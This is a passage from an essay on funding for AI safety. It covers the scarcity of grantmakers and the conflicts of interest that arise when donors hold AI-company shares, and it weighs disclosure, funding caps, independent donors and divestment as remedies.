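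There also aren't enough people to run more funds. As of spring 2026, an estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025, though it made more than $140 million in grants that year, up from $40 million the year before. The growth came mostly from tripling the staff, and the grants apparently did about as much good per dollar as before, which suggests that good projects had gone unfunded because nobody had time to look at them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the organisation closed an open call for proposals because it needed its staff to find founders for projects that nobody had proposed.

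Going by the bulletin's staff numbers, the newest money seems to have the fewest people to direct it. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people on AI safety for $1 billion of expected grants, or $14 million each. Longview has 13 for $350 million, or $27 million each, and the OpenAI Foundation has two for $250 million, or $125 million each. An Anthropic employee who wants independent advice next spring will find few people to ask, and may well leave the money in a donor-advised fund. More than a third of U.S. donor-advised accounts make no grants in a given year.

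### Keeping the judgement independent

These donors may simply be funding what they believe in. Many of Anthropic's early staff joined because they feared AI, and would probably have given to safety groups wherever they worked. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about staff spending their money on improving their own industry, since they know it better than anyone. But he warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. An Anthropic employee wrote that holding shares doesn't affect their decisions much. That may well be true, but people are poor judges of their own bias, and the grantee's bias matters more here than the donor's.

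Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and a group that assesses AI companies has no good excuse for avoiding it. But listing only large gifts isn't enough. With a reporting threshold like Epoch AI's, a hundred employees of one company could give $50,000 each, $5 million in all, without being listed. It would be better to publish the share of the budget that comes from people with a large stake in AI companies, as one member of the movement proposed.

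Disclosure tells readers about a conflict without removing it, so journalists often step aside instead. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list their close relationships and financial interests, allows them to be taken off a case, and forbids staff to trade in certain companies. These rules deal with individuals. The public version of Coefficient Giving's policy doesn't mention the biggest conflict, that the couple whose money the staff give away put a large block of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit.

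Caps are stronger but much harder to meet. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. A 50% cap lets the main funder give one dollar for every dollar from others, while a 20% cap lets it give one for every four. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. To stay within a 50% cap, it would need to raise another $22.7 million elsewhere, around ten times what all its other listed donors have given since 2022. A strict cap would therefore shrink Epoch AI long before making it independent. For a group that assesses AI companies, the cap should also apply to the combined donations of everyone with a large stake in those companies.

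More independent funders would help most, and Coefficient Giving also wants them, for other reasons. It admits it was slow to increase its technical safety grants, and is glad that a smaller fund was already supporting such work. It also finds that some groups need a particular kind of donor. For example, a conservative think tank has more influence on conservatives if its donors are conservative. Coefficient Giving estimates that the grants it recommends to other donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as the next grant Good Ventures would make in AI safety. A donor without AI shares is especially valuable to groups that want to restrict AI companies, because that donor loses no money if the groups succeed.

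Donors can also deal with the conflict by giving up the shares. The stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a nonprofit was then worth $500 million, and the nonprofit will reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). That removed their personal conflict, but a nonprofit that still holds the shares has more to give when the price rises, so a grantee that persuaded Congress to restrict Anthropic might shrink its own funder's budget. If Bass's $7.7 billion is about right, halving Anthropic's share price would cost the couple's philanthropy some $3.9 billion, nearly four years of its AI grants at the 2026 rate.

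Anthropic's founders used to have a reason to keep their shares, because giving them away meant losing votes. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 partly to remove doubt about his role in its grants, given his marriage to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Asked about the couple's stake, he said that it was her decision and that she didn't plan to part with all of it, partly because the shares carried important votes. Since the company's listing, the founders can give away nearly all their shares and keep their influence, so that reason mostly no longer applies.

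The cleanest arrangement would be for donors to give their shares to a recipient that sells them as soon as the lockup allows and diversifies the proceeds. The donors would give up any later rise in the price, which could be enormous, but their grantees could then call for a pause in AI development without reducing their own funding.
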